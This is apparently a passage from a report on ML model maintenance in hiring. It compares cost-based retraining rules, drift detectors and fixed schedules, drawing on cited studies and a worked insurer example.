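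The electricity data show why the decision to retrain has to take cost into account. When the cost of retraining was high, the new method retrained 0.1 times per trial on average, close to the ideal of zero. When the cost was low, it retrained 2.5 times, which was too few, since the ideal was 5.6. A standard drift detector retrained once on average in both cases, because it responds only to changes in the data.

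The older method comes from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023). It builds on a 2015 proposal by Žliobaitė and colleagues that a model should be updated only if the gain exceeds the cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis added the idea of counting a model's errors mainly on cases like the ones it now has to score. The insurer therefore needn't retrain just because its model misjudges former sales staff, if hardly any of them now apply.

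Their simplest rule is to retrain when the estimated cost of keeping the old model passes a threshold chosen from past data. On electricity prices, this rule retrained 2.4 times on average and cost 8% more than the best possible schedule, compared with 17% more for never retraining. Two drift detectors retrained 12 and 20 times and cost 157% and 286% more than the best schedule, although their models were 4 or 5 percentage points more accurate. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money depends on the cost the owner assigns to an error, which in hiring is as disputed as the value of performance.

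### A yearly schedule or a trigger

Drift detectors did badly in a large comparison by Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, too, but there a fixed schedule was usually the best choice. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations with artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each model had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, accuracy on the artificial data after the change was:

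| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that kept reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detected a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to chance variation and used up most of its budget before anything had changed. The statistical test missed most gradual change. Triggers did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

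These results support yearly retraining in hiring less strongly than they seem to. Dasari's models received the true outcome immediately after each prediction, which never happens in hiring. The simulated changes were also drastic enough to make an old model no better than chance. Each model had a fixed budget, so the study compares ways of spending it and can't show whether retraining was worth the money.

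Dasari also found that the choice of schedule hardly mattered for models that learned a little from every new case. Such models would be hard to use in hiring because two applicants with identical answers could get different scores on the same day, and the employer would never have a stable score to validate.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested the more realistic case of delayed outcomes. A cautious policy that learned from experience when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. So a well-designed trigger can outperform a fixed schedule, although a simple alarm often won't.

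Retraining on a schedule makes most sense for a large vendor that has gradually changing applicants, receives thousands of ratings a year and can spread the cost over many clients. SHL's yearly refresh suits such a vendor better than it suits a single employer with a custom model. Retraining on a trigger makes more sense when hires are few, validation is expensive and change comes in identifiable steps, such as the arrival of a new chatbot. The yearly validity coefficient shouldn't be the trigger, because with 100 hires a year it varies so much by chance that the insurer would repeat the mistake of Dasari's error threshold.

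*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining in such cases when the probability of a real change is greater than the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. For the large employer in the invented example, this threshold is $150,000/$420,000, or 36%. For the small employer it is $150,000/$42,000, or 3.6. No probability can exceed 1, so the small employer should not retrain for one year's hires, however sure it is that a real change has occurred. The probability should start higher after a known event, so a modest shift in scores the month after a chatbot takes over routine calls is more likely to reflect a real change than the same shift in a quiet month.

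The insurer could combine the two by reviewing its model every year and after any major change in the job, but retraining only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Dasari instead suggested retraining regularly, with extra rounds when a detector raises an alert, but did not test this combination.

Any retraining interval has to be longer than the time it takes to build and check a model. In Dasari's simulations, retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, which blocked every second scheduled run. A vendor that needs 14 months to collect ratings and validate a new model can't responsibly replace it every 12 months.
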